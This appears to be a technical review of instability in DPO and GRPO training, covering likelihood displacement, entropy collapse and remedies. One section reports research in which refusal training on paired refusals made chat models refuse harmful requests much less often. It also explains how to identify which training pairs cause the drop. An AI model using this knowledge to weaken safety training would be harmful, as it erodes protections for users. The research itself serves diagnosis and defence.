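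Yan and colleagues' toy experiment is more useful than their explanation of its results. They trained a small network to choose among ten responses to each of four prompts. Two of the ten responses never appeared in the preference data. The preferred responses first became more likely, then declined, and probability moved to the unseen ones. This effect was mildest when both the preferred and the rejected responses began with a probability of 0.12, to simulate answers the model would write itself, and worse when both began at 0.02, to simulate answers from another source.

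### Where the probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, coined the term likelihood displacement for the drop in a preferred answer's probability during training, and asked which answers become more likely instead. They call displacement benign if the probability goes to answers about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

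In their first experiment, each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed. After ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of preferred token | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
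|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes | none notable |

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes". Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between training examples, long answers or the preceding round of fine-tuning. This experiment used a single training example and one-token answers, which rules out interference and answer length as causes. The effect also appeared in models that had skipped the preceding round of fine-tuning.

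Preferred answers can become less likely because of how a language model scores tokens. At each position, the model computes a vector called the hidden representation, and each token's score is the inner product of this vector with the token's own vector. When DPO trains on a pair of one-token answers, it moves the hidden representation in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$, the difference between the two tokens' vectors. This also raises the score of any other token whose vector points in that direction.

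A made-up example with a single dimension, running from disagreement to agreement, shows how this can go wrong. "Never" is at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden representation in the direction of the difference between them, which is +1, towards agreement. The score of "Never" falls by 2 and that of "No" by 1, while that of "Yes" rises by 1. "No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has overtaken both. Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, but Razin and colleagues' theory has the same structure, and it predicts that the preferred token falls further the more its vector resembles the rejected one's.

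The lost probability can also go to whatever output the model already gave the highest probability, which *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls the squeezing effect. The effect comes from softmax, which converts token scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Lowering one token's log-probability by gradient descent raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of those tokens gains the most.

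Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and the last is the rejected token. One large step to push it down (a step size of 1 on the scores) changes the probabilities to about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The rejected token loses less than one percentage point, but the top token gains about ten, mostly from the other two. The distortion would be weaker if the rejected token had been likely to begin with.

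In DPO, the part of the update that raises the preferred answer's probability can offset this effect. At the first token where the two answers differ, the preceding text is the same, so the softmax terms cancel. After that token the contexts differ, and the terms no longer cancel exactly.

To test the idea on real models, Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on 5,000 preference pairs with Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They tracked the preferred answers, the rejected answers and paraphrases of each, and nearly all of them became less likely. The exception was the sequence made up of the model's most likely token at each position, whose average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes over the data. A model that gives its top token such high probability tends to repeat itself, which may explain the looping phrases people see after long DPO runs.

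The effect also occurs in vision-language models and with methods other than DPO. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) links squeezing in vision-language models to rejected answers that are too easy to tell apart from the preferred ones. A thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), extends the analysis to GRPO, which also lowers the probability of tokens in failed answers.

### Refusal training that made models refuse less

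Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement matters for safety. They took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, and trained them with DPO to refuse more. Each model generated two answers to every harmful request in the SORRY-Bench dataset, and a separate judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. If both answers had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

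Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. They fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. These runs trained the models only to refuse, without the helpfulness training that often competes with safety training.

Most of this comes from the training data. Because the models already refused so often, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO was therefore mostly lowering the probability of one refusal in favor of another, much like "Never" in favor of "No", and the probability shifted to compliant answers. When the team trained separately on pairs of refusals and pairs of non-refusals, refusal rates dropped in both cases.

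To find the responsible pairs in advance, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden representations over all positions of the preferred answer, and $H_l$ the same for the rejected one:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly and that displacement is likely. The formula has the same structure as the entanglement condition but uses hidden representations instead of gradients, so computing the score takes only one pass of the model over the dataset.

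The score predicted displacement well. On UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, the team trained models on groups of 512 pairs taken from five levels of the ranking. The change in the preferred answers' likelihood followed the ranking exactly, with the largest drop in the highest-scoring group and increases in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, because the model can treat two refusals as equivalent even when they share few words.

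The plain score tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer, so the team used a length-corrected version for the refusal data. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates above their starting level. Adding a term that directly rewards the preferred answer's likelihood also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Filtering worked only when the team discarded at least 85% of the pairs. When they kept more than 15%, refusal rates fell again.

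Models are often trained on answers they have just written themselves, as is commonly advised, but these results suggest that this does not always prevent displacement. Ren and Sutherland's theory supports the advice because such answers are not improbable, and the toy experiment supports it too. However, the harmful refusal pairs were the models' own answers, and a set of human-labeled answers from a variety of other models caused no displacement. Sampling twice from a model that nearly always refuses usually gives two refusals. Fresh samples probably help only if the two answers also differ in the behavior being trained.

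An experiment at Meta fits this reading. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, with pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Accuracy on 500 test problems was 53.7% when all the training answers came from the starting model and 58.9% when the model wrote new ones every 100 updates. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of displacement, so other advantages of fresh data may account for some of the gain.

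### When a falling probability is harmless

A lower probability for the preferred answer is not necessarily a problem, because the effect of a drop depends on the answer's length. A drop of 5 in natural log-probability makes a one-token answer about 150 times less likely. Spread evenly over 500 tokens, the same drop makes each token only about 1% less likely, a change too small for a reader to notice.

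The drop in a preferred answer's likelihood is rarely spread evenly across its tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* found that a small set of outlier tokens accounted for a significant part of the change in likelihood. This helps explain how DPO can improve a model's writing while making the preferred answers less likely.

Whether a fall in the preferred answer's probability is a problem also depends on how good that answer was. In many datasets it is just the better of two drafts, and a well-trained model should learn to write something better than either. UltraFeedback contains a pair in which the preferred answer is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the rejected one is the same sentence without "the protagonist" and "a". It doesn't matter if a model writes neither. But if the preferred answer is a correct proof, working code or an expert's demonstration,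 its probability should rise or at least hold steady.

Razin and colleagues suspect that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has a good record. Displacement is dangerous when a small change of wording reverses the meaning, or when most alternatives to the preferred answer are bad. Refusals meet both conditions. Log-probabilities alone cannot show whether displacement has harmed a particular run, so it is useful to sample new answers and check what replaced the old ones, for example by measuring the refusal rate or accuracy.

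### Llama 3's two changes

Meta's developers had these problems while training Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that they used DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, and changed the loss in two ways.

First, the developers left formatting tokens, including the token that ends an answer, out of the loss. With those tokens in the loss, models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. The developers hypothesized that because these tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected answer, DPO tries to make them more and less likely at the same time. This is plausible because the end token follows different text in each answer, so the push to stop after the preferred answer and the push to continue after the rejected one don't cancel.

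They also added 0.2 times the negative log-likelihood of the preferred answer to the loss. Unlike the DPO loss, this term increases whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely, even if the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens. The term trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, so its benefit is limited by their quality.

Meta's data selection probably helped as well. The developers used recent answers from their best models and discarded pairs that annotators had rated as nearly equal, which should remove many of the pairs with high CHES scores. They did not report each change's effect separately, so the report is good evidence that the symptoms occurred in a large project but weaker evidence about which change fixed them.

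### DPO-Shift

A simpler idea is to push the rejected answer down less hard. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected answer's part of the loss by a factor $f$ slightly below 1:

$$u = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - f\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]$$

If both log-probabilities fall by the same amount $d$, the ordinary DPO loss does not change. With $f = 0.95$, the same fall lowers $u$ by $0.05\,\beta d$ and so increases the loss. With $f = 1.05$, it raises $u$ by that amount, so training can keep reducing the loss by making both answers less likely. Yang and colleagues tried $f = 1.05$ on Llama 3-8B, and the model quickly began to produce unreadable text.

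The drawback of a smaller $f$ is a weaker contrast between good and bad answers. Yang and colleagues proved that, after one step, the gain in the preferred answer's log-probability and the change in a smoothed measure of how well the model ranks the pairs are both proportional to $1 - f$. On UltraFeedback, the gain was positive for 71% of pairs, and the ranking got worse for 82%. Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4o marked out of ten, reflect this trade-off.

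| Factor $f$ | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 6.513 | 6.875 |
| 0.95 | 6.444 | 6.875 |
| 0.9 | 6.738 | 6.725 |
| 0.8 | 6.731 | 6.869 |
| 0.5 | 6.118 | 6.150 |

At $f = 0.5$, both models did clearly worse than with ordinary DPO. The best settings beat DPO by about 0.2 points. That improvement may be partly luck, because the team tried sixteen settings in all and Llama's score moves by 0.3 between neighboring values of $f$.

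In the most informative row, 0.95, perplexity on the preferred answers was 4.5, against 19.0 for ordinary DPO, so the typical probability per token was about 22% instead of 5%. Yet neither model scored higher on MT-Bench. Making preferred answers more likely evidently does not by itself improve the answers a model writes, at least on ordinary chat.

### The disentanglement band

The right balance between the two pushes depends on the gradients, which change during training. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, work out what it should be at each step. Give the upward push a weight $d_w$ and the downward push a weight $d_l$, and let $\rho$ be the cosine between the two gradients. When $\rho$ is positive, as it usually is, the preferred answer doesn't fall and the rejected one doesn't rise as long as

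$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}$$

They call this range the disentanglement band. In the earlier example, with gradients of length 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.8, it runs from 1.6 to 2.5. DPO always uses a ratio of 1, which is below the band, so both answers became less likely. Chen and colleagues' remedy, reward calibration, rescales the two pushes so that the ratio equals $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, which is 2 here, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. The preferred answer then becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. As the cosine approaches 1, the band narrows to nothing, so no choice of weights can separate two answers that the model treats as nearly identical.

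Computing exact gradients for every pair would be slow, so the method estimates their lengths from the last layer and averages the estimates over recent steps. This added little training time. Training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with lightweight adapters took about 11.4 hours instead of 11, and full training of a much smaller model took 59 minutes instead of 50.

In the main result, calibration raised the Mistral model's average score on six benchmarks from 24.3 with plain DPO to 36.4. However, the plain DPO run did unusually badly. It scored 11.7% on MMLU-Pro, roughly what guessing would give on a test with up to ten options per question, while most other methods scored about 30%. On three of the tests, its scores matched those of another failed run to two decimal places. That other run scored zero on both mathematics tests, but the plain DPO run's mathematics scores were normal.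 This pattern suggests a broken run or a scoring fault more than gradual displacement.

Calibration changed little when the uncalibrated run had already trained well. The score for DPO on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 44.8 to 45.3, and most other methods moved by a few tenths of a point, some of them downwards. Reward calibration therefore looks useful mainly as a low-overhead safeguard against bad runs.

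As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland proposed fine-tuning the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before DPO, so that DPO would not have to lower the probability of text that was already improbable. This made the model slightly worse at first, with ChatGPT, as judge, preferring its answers to the ordinary model's 47% of the time. After four rounds of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its answers 69% of the time, although Claude, another judge, preferred them only 60% of the time. The drawback is that the method first trains the model to produce bad answers, which would make little sense if those answers were dangerous.

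### Loss spikes, learning rate, length and β

Displacement is usually gradual and leaves the loss smooth, but in DPO the loss itself can also be unstable. Yu, Qiu and Fu (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model with $\beta = 0.1$. The loss was 4.95 at step 500 and 6.38 at step 1,500, then jumped to 33.75 at step 4,500 and eventually fell to 0.015.

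They didn't diagnose the spike, but suggested the learning rate, the data or the hardware as possible causes. Every DPO run starts with a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69, because the policy and the reference model are identical, so a loss of 4.95 means the run was going wrong well before the spike. When $u$ is very negative, the loss is roughly $-u$, so a loss of 33.75 at $\beta = 0.1$ means the gap had moved about 340 units in the wrong direction.

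The learning rate is the most likely cause. Yu and colleagues give it as "5*10e-5", which is 0.0005 as written and 0.00005 if they meant 5e-5. Even the lower figure is about 80 times the rate that Yang and colleagues used for DPO-Shift, although the comparison is loose because adapters like the ones in this run tolerate higher rates. The updates were probably noisy too. The run made three passes over 11,000 pairs in more than 30,000 steps, which implies about one pair per update despite a listed batch size of 500.

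The final loss was very low, but the model's answers overlapped less with the reference answers than they had before training. One standard measure of overlap fell from 0.30 to 0.23. Without a matched run that had no spike, we can't tell whether the spike contributed to this drop.

Lanchantin and colleagues also had frequent instabilities with DPO, including sudden divergence. Raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimizer, reduced the number of collapses but slowed learning. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by the sum of epsilon and a measure of the gradient's recent size. DPO gradients become tiny once the model has separated most pairs, and dividing one tiny number by another can turn noise into a full-sized step. A larger epsilon prevents this, which is plausibly why it helped.

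Response length matters because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. A change of 0.05 per token adds up to 25 over 500 tokens, as large as the final gap in the first example. *AdaDPO* (2026) is a variant that adjusts the weights of the two answers using the ratio of their probabilities. On long responses, small differences accumulated into huge ratios that repeatedly reached the method's limit. Averaging over tokens made training smoother, especially when $\beta$ was small.

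*Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, averages log-probabilities over each answer's tokens in the DPO loss, mainly so that length isn't mistaken for quality. This averaging puts its $\beta$ of 5 on a different scale from Llama 3's 0.1. Divided by answer length, the 5 becomes 0.1 per token for a 50-token answer, the same as Llama 3's setting, and 0.01 for a 500-token answer.

Ren and Sutherland point out that the effect of $\beta$ changes during a run. The table shows the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$ for the first example, in which the gap grew by 23.

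| $\beta$ | Weight at the start | Weight after the gap has grown by 23 | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0044 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0091 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.000005 | 0.002% |

A large $\beta$ produces large gradients at first, but they shrink almost to zero once the model has separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. With a small $\beta$, the gradients start smaller but last longer, so a long run can reduce the rejected answer's probability much further and lower the preferred answer's probability too. Lowering $\beta$ to stabilize training may therefore make displacement worse, unless the developer also shortens the run or lowers the learning rate.

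## Entropy that vanishes or blows up: a search agent trained with GRPO

DPO can train on a fixed set of answer pairs, but GRPO needs a policy that keeps generating different answers to the same prompt. Training can destroy that useful variety by driving entropy towards zero or by letting it blow up.

Verma ran into both problems while training a search agent. The agent is Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that answers factual questions by querying a search tool over Wikipedia. Verma trained five versions with GRPO, each controlling entropy in a different way.

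| Version | Entropy control | Entropy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | None | 0.188 → 0.070 over 250 steps | Answers became alike and learning stalled |
| v2 | Large entropy bonus | Exploded | Incoherent text |
| v3 | Smaller entropy bonus | No stable level | At best a temporary peak in accuracy |
| v4 | Clip-higher alone | Fell, but later than in v1 | Collapsed |
| v5 | Clip-Cov and clip-higher, no bonus | 0.73, easing to about 0.64 by step 750 | Best of the five |

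One author did these runs on a small budget, using one or a few processors at a time. Verma's entropy plot interpolates between a few logged values, so the endpoints are more reliable than the shapes of the curves.

### Why reinforcement learning lowers entropy

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that scored well. The policy mostly samples answers that are already likely, so those get most of the reinforcement and become even more likely. The policy then samples fewer alternatives and finds fewer new successes to learn from. Eventually all the answers in a group are the same and get the same reward, which leaves GRPO with no signal to reverse the narrowing. The run continues without crashing, but more training doesn't help. This happened in Verma's v1.

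Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, worked out when an update lowers entropy. For a simple policy-gradient step with learning rate $\eta$, the change in entropy at one position is approximately

$$H(\pi_{k+1}) - H(\pi_k) \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi_k(a),\; \pi_k(a)\,A(a)\big)$$

where $a$ is a possible next token, $A(a)$ is its advantage, and the covariance runs over tokens drawn from the policy. Entropy falls when the likely tokens are also the ones with high advantages. This is the normal state of affairs in a competent model, whose favorite tokens are usually right, and Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive during training.

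For a single sampled token $y_i$, they use a simpler quantity:

$$c_i = \big(\log \pi(y_i) - \overline{\log \pi}\big)\big(A_i - \bar{A}\big)$$

The bars denote averages over the batch. The average log-probability is roughly the negative of the entropy, so it is about −0.7 when the entropy is 0.7. If the average advantage is zero, four typical tokens have the values below.

| Token's probability | Advantage | $c_i$ | Effect on entropy |
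|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1 | +0.59 | lowers it |
| 0.9 | −1 | −0.59 | raises it |
| 0.05 | +1 | −2.30 | raises it |
| 0.05 | −1 | +2.30 | lowers it |

Penalizing a rare token narrows the distribution, as does rewarding one that is already likely, and here the penalties have the larger effect. The distribution stays varied only if rare tokens are sometimes rewarded.

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve that links reward $R$ to entropy in runs where nobody intervenes:

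$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The positive constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. Reward is highest, at $b - a$, when entropy is zero. With made-up values of $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.8$, reward rises from 0.25 to 0.43 as entropy falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and lowering entropy to zero would add only another 0.07. In the paper's experiments, about three quarters of both the entropy loss and the improvement came in the first twelfth of training. In effect, the policy becomes more accurate by becoming less varied, and it stops improving when it has little variety left.

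How fast entropy collapses also depends on the starting model. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone and computer apps. Under GRPO, entropy collapsed early in Qwen3 models but not in Qwen2.5 32B. Qwen2.5 began with a success rate of nearly 40% on one test set, compared with less than 10% for the Qwen3 models, whose long reasoning interfered with the task.

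### How an entropy bonus causes a blow-up

The obvious remedy is to add an entropy bonus, $\alpha H$, to the objective. For a single choice of token, the policy that maximizes reward plus this bonus gives each token a probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is the expected reward after choosing it. DPO is derived from the same solution, which takes this form when the reference model gives all tokens equal probability.

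This solution is extremely sensitive to $\alpha$ because language models have such large vocabularies. Suppose a vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, about as many as Qwen3's, and one token's reward is 0.1 higher than any other's.

| Bonus coefficient $\alpha$ | Best probability for the good token |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 99.97% |
| 0.0075 | 80% |
| 0.01 | 13% |

With an entropy bonus of 0.01, each bad token is still 22,000 times less likely than the good one, but the bad tokens together have 87% of the probability. Training may not reach this optimum, but the bonus pushes the policy toward it. When the choice of token doesn't affect the reward, the best policy under any positive bonus is to choose at random.

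The entropy blow-up can then reinforce itself. As the text gets noisier, more groups fail completely, and in those groups the policy learns only from the entropy bonus. Adam can then turn even a weak bonus into full-sized steps, as it can with DPO's tiny late gradients.

Verma's v2 ended in incoherent noise. The book's summary tables give different outcomes for v3, which had a smaller bonus. In one, the pressure towards collapse returns, and in the other, entropy explodes more slowly and accuracy peaks temporarily. Verma concludes that a global bonus has no stable setting, because the pressure to collapse changes during training while the bonus stays fixed. That is plausible, and the PPO runs of Zheng, Dou and colleagues were similarly sensitive to an entropy bonus. But the chapter on v2 and v3 gives no coefficients, so readers will find it hard to tell how thorough the search was. Verma's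 catalog of failures even lists a bonus of about 0.001 among the remedies for collapse.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) includes an alternative method that varies the coefficient of the entropy bonus during training to keep entropy above a set threshold. This answers Verma's objection to a fixed force, but it adds a threshold to choose.

### Eruptions without a bonus

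An agent's entropy can also rise sharply even when training doesn't reward uncertainty. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, trained agents to do household tasks in a text game and to shop on a simulated website. Entropy fell at first, then repeatedly shot up and subsided.

In their account, entropy first falls because the model learns the required format, which moves probability from many kinds of malformed action to a few valid ones. After that, successful and failed episodes have much the same hidden representations, so lowering the probability of a failed episode also lowers that of successful ones. DPO can likewise make a preferred answer less likely along with the rejected one. The lost probability spreads over other text, and entropy rises. The policy then samples more varied episodes, which interfere with one another less, so the successful ones regain probability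 and the policy narrows again, restoring the conditions for another sharp rise in entropy.

Li and colleagues sampled 1,024 episodes at each of several checkpoints to measure the effect on quality. Repeated sentences and invented product details became much more common during eruptions, and these problems could persist from one cycle to the next.

Their remedy is an extra loss that pushes the representations of correct and incorrect episodes apart. A Llama model that had collapsed to a 0% success rate under GRPO reached 79.69% in a separate run with the extra loss. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not collapsed, gained only 2.81 percentage points on the household tasks. The Llama result is good evidence that interference matters, at least for some models. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* also traces collapses in search agents to correct answers whose probability stops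 rising or falls.

These cycles complicate Verma's account because some of the swings in the search agent's entropy may come from training on multi-step tasks, regardless of how entropy is controlled.

### Clip-higher

*DAPO* introduced clip-higher, which changes PPO's clip instead of adding a bonus. The usual clip lets a token's probability rise by a factor of up to 1.2 before the token's own gradient becomes zero. A promising rare token at 0.01 can therefore rise only to 0.012, but a token already at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1, because its limit would be 1.08.

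*DAPO* raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, so the rare token can now rise from 0.01 to 0.0128 in one batch. The small difference compounds over many batches. If the clip were the only restraint, a token that rose by the maximum in every batch would need 22 batches to get from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old limit and 16 under the new one. *DAPO* left the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it would let the policy drive the probabilities of rare tokens to zero.

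*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the two limits separately on mathematics. Removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower one reduced it, as expected from the arithmetic. The paper argues that suitable clipping can prevent collapse without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty.

Clip-higher only postponed the collapse in Verma's v4. It lets the probability of rare tokens rise faster when they appear in successful attempts, but training still favors likely tokens and suppresses rare ones that appear in failed attempts. Verma warns that the delay is easy to mistake for a cure, because entropy can look stable for a few hundred steps, which is longer than many tests last.

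### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues' two remedies act on the tokens that lower entropy most. Clip-Cov randomly picks a few tokens whose $c_i$ lies within a set range and removes them from the update. KL-Cov keeps the tokens with the highest $c_i$ in the update but adds a KL penalty to limit how far their probabilities move. Qwen2.5 models trained with these methods scored higher than those trained with plain GRPO, by an average of about 2 percentage points at 7 billion parameters and about 6 at 32 billion.

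Clip-Cov and KL-Cov affect very few tokens. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), the original Clip-Cov settings remove 0.02% of tokens, or 20 in a batch of 100,000, chosen from those with $c_i$ between 1 and 5. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) uses the same fraction for KL-Cov, with a penalty coefficient of 1.

Verma describes Clip-Cov as a restraint on tokens about which the model is already confident, but it also seems to exempt rare tokens in failed answers from penalties, and this is probably its main effect once entropy is low. At an entropy of 0.7, an almost certain token needs an advantage above 1.4 for $c_i$ to reach 1, which can happen when only one or two answers in a group are right. At an entropy of 0.1, it would need an advantage above 10. For a token with a probability of 0.05 in a failed answer, $c_i$ reaches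 1 at an advantage of about −0.44 when entropy is 0.7 and about −0.35 when it is 0.1.

Verma's v5 used the original Clip-Cov settings, an upper clip limit of 0.28 and no entropy bonus. Verma describes the entropy as oscillating, with each swing smaller than the last. An early journal entry gave the equilibrium as 0.73, but at step 750 entropy was still falling slowly towards 0.64, which is nine times the final level in v1.

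The evidence that this made a better agent is weaker. Between steps 500 and 750, accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 5.6 on another, but each set had only about 36 questions, so the gains amount to three and two more correct answers. On the second set, TriviaQA, accuracy peaked at 66.7%, compared with 55.6% in one evaluation with 500 questions and 44.0% in another. Verma hasn't reconciled these two larger evaluations, though v5 remained the best of its family in both.

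The v5 results can't be attributed to Clip-Cov alone, because the run also used clip-higher and a reward that gave credit for good search behavior only when the answer was correct. Verma briefly mentions an ablation without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed up while accuracy fluctuated. If that run otherwise matched v5, the other changes were enough to prevent an entropy collapse, and Clip-Cov made learning steadier.

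Clip-Cov can also fail outright. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov scored 60.8% on a mathematics test at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Its answers ran to the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Around the time of the failure, most updates had no reward differences to learn from and no tokens for Clip-Cov to remove, so the method couldn't help.

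### What to watch besides entropy

Low entropy isn't always a sign of failure. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* also trained models with GTPO, a method that drove entropy close to zero early in training. The 3-billion-parameter model still scored 61.0% on the same mathematics test, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.0%. Across the methods compared, higher entropy did not reliably go with higher accuracy. Cui and colleagues' curve applies within a run that nobody adjusts, so it can't be used to rank methods by their entropy.

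Verma therefore recommends stopping a run only when entropy is low, rewards within groups hardly vary, and accuracy on held-out questions has stopped improving. Low entropy alone is a reason to save a checkpoint and look more closely.

The agent's behavior can give an earlier warning. In four later runs, Verma normalized each part of the reward separately, but none of them beat v5. The number of search turns per question became erratic and spiked about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests treating 1.5 times the usual number of turns as an alarm, but notes that this multiplier is based only on these runs. This leaves time to save a checkpoint before the collapse for a possible rollback.

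### The same collapse in a coding agent

The fastest collapse in Verma's runs came on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model must fix real bugs in software projects. The model, Qwen3-14B, worked in a sandbox through typed commands and earned a reward only if the project's tests passed. In the first run, SW1, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps and the model's outputs shrank to about four tokens, while the job kept running normally.

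| Run | Main changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SW1 | Plain GRPO on all the model's weights, clip of 0.2, no KL penalty | Collapsed within 30 steps |
| SW2 | Clip-Cov and a KL penalty of 0.001 | Entropy held |
| SW3 | Stronger Clip-Cov and KL penalty, new learning rate | Entropy stable, reward declining |
| SW4 | Equal weight for each answer regardless of length, partial rewards | First stable reward, then overfitting |
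| SW5 | More problems, constant learning rate | Collapsed at steps 18–22 |
| SW6 | Lower, gradually falling learning rate, stronger Clip-Cov, KL penalty of 0.01 | Stable to step 146, but no new bugs solved |

Verma attributes SW1's collapse to the symmetric clip and the scarcity of successes. The second cause is easy to believe, because if 5% of attempts succeed, a group of eight has a 66% chance of containing no successes.

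The learning rate seems at least as likely a cause as the clip. SW1 used 0.00001, which is 10 to 20 times the range Verma later settled on for this model. According to the book's reference table, this rate makes small models collapse at about step 30. The later runs fit this explanation, since SW5 collapsed with a constant learning rate, apparently with Clip-Cov still switched on, and SW6 did not collapse with a lower rate that shrank over time.

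The table shows that most of these runs changed several things at once, although one chapter presents them as a series of single changes. Verma elsewhere calls SW2 a bundle of fixes. The runs show that the collapse was preventable, but they are weaker evidence of which change prevented it.

Training was stable in SW6, but the model did not improve. Entropy fell from 0.508 to 0.296 while the average reward fell from 0.196 to 0.181, and only about 5% of attempts passed any test. Partial rewards for actions such as running commands and producing edits gave GRPO differences between attempts to learn from, but they taught the model to take those actions without fixing the bugs. Verma concludes that the model solved too few of these bugs for reinforcement learning to build on.

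### Too much supervised training before GRPO

A policy can also lose its variety before reinforcement learning begins. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, and then train the most accurate checkpoint with GRPO. Aphale and Liu (2026) tested this way of choosing a checkpoint on programming problems in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*.

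They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 solved problems, saved checkpoints after 1.0 to 5.8 passes over the data, and then ran the same 400 steps of GRPO on each one. The table shows averages over three runs. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled program passes all the tests, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten does.

| Supervised passes | Entropy before GRPO | Pass@1 before GRPO | Peak pass@10 during GRPO | Pass@10 after GRPO |
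|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

The checkpoint that looked best before GRPO did worst afterwards on both measures, but how much worse is less clear. The gap between the least and most heavily trained checkpoints is 32 percentage points at the peak but only 4 in the final evaluation, which drew 128 samples per problem instead of 20. The most heavily trained checkpoint even scored higher in the final evaluation than at its supposed peak, so the two evaluations can't be directly comparable.

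Aphale and Liu explain the failure through groups in which every answer gets the same reward. If each answer succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $g$ answers has no signal with probability

$$(1-p)^g + p^g$$

With groups of eight, more than half the groups are useless when $p$ drops below 8.3%. The most heavily trained checkpoint began at 18.7%, where about 19% of groups are useless. In one run, its pass@1 had fallen to 2.0% by step 200, where 85% are useless. This explains why the policy struggled to recover, but not why its accuracy fell in the first place, since answers can be similar without being wrong.

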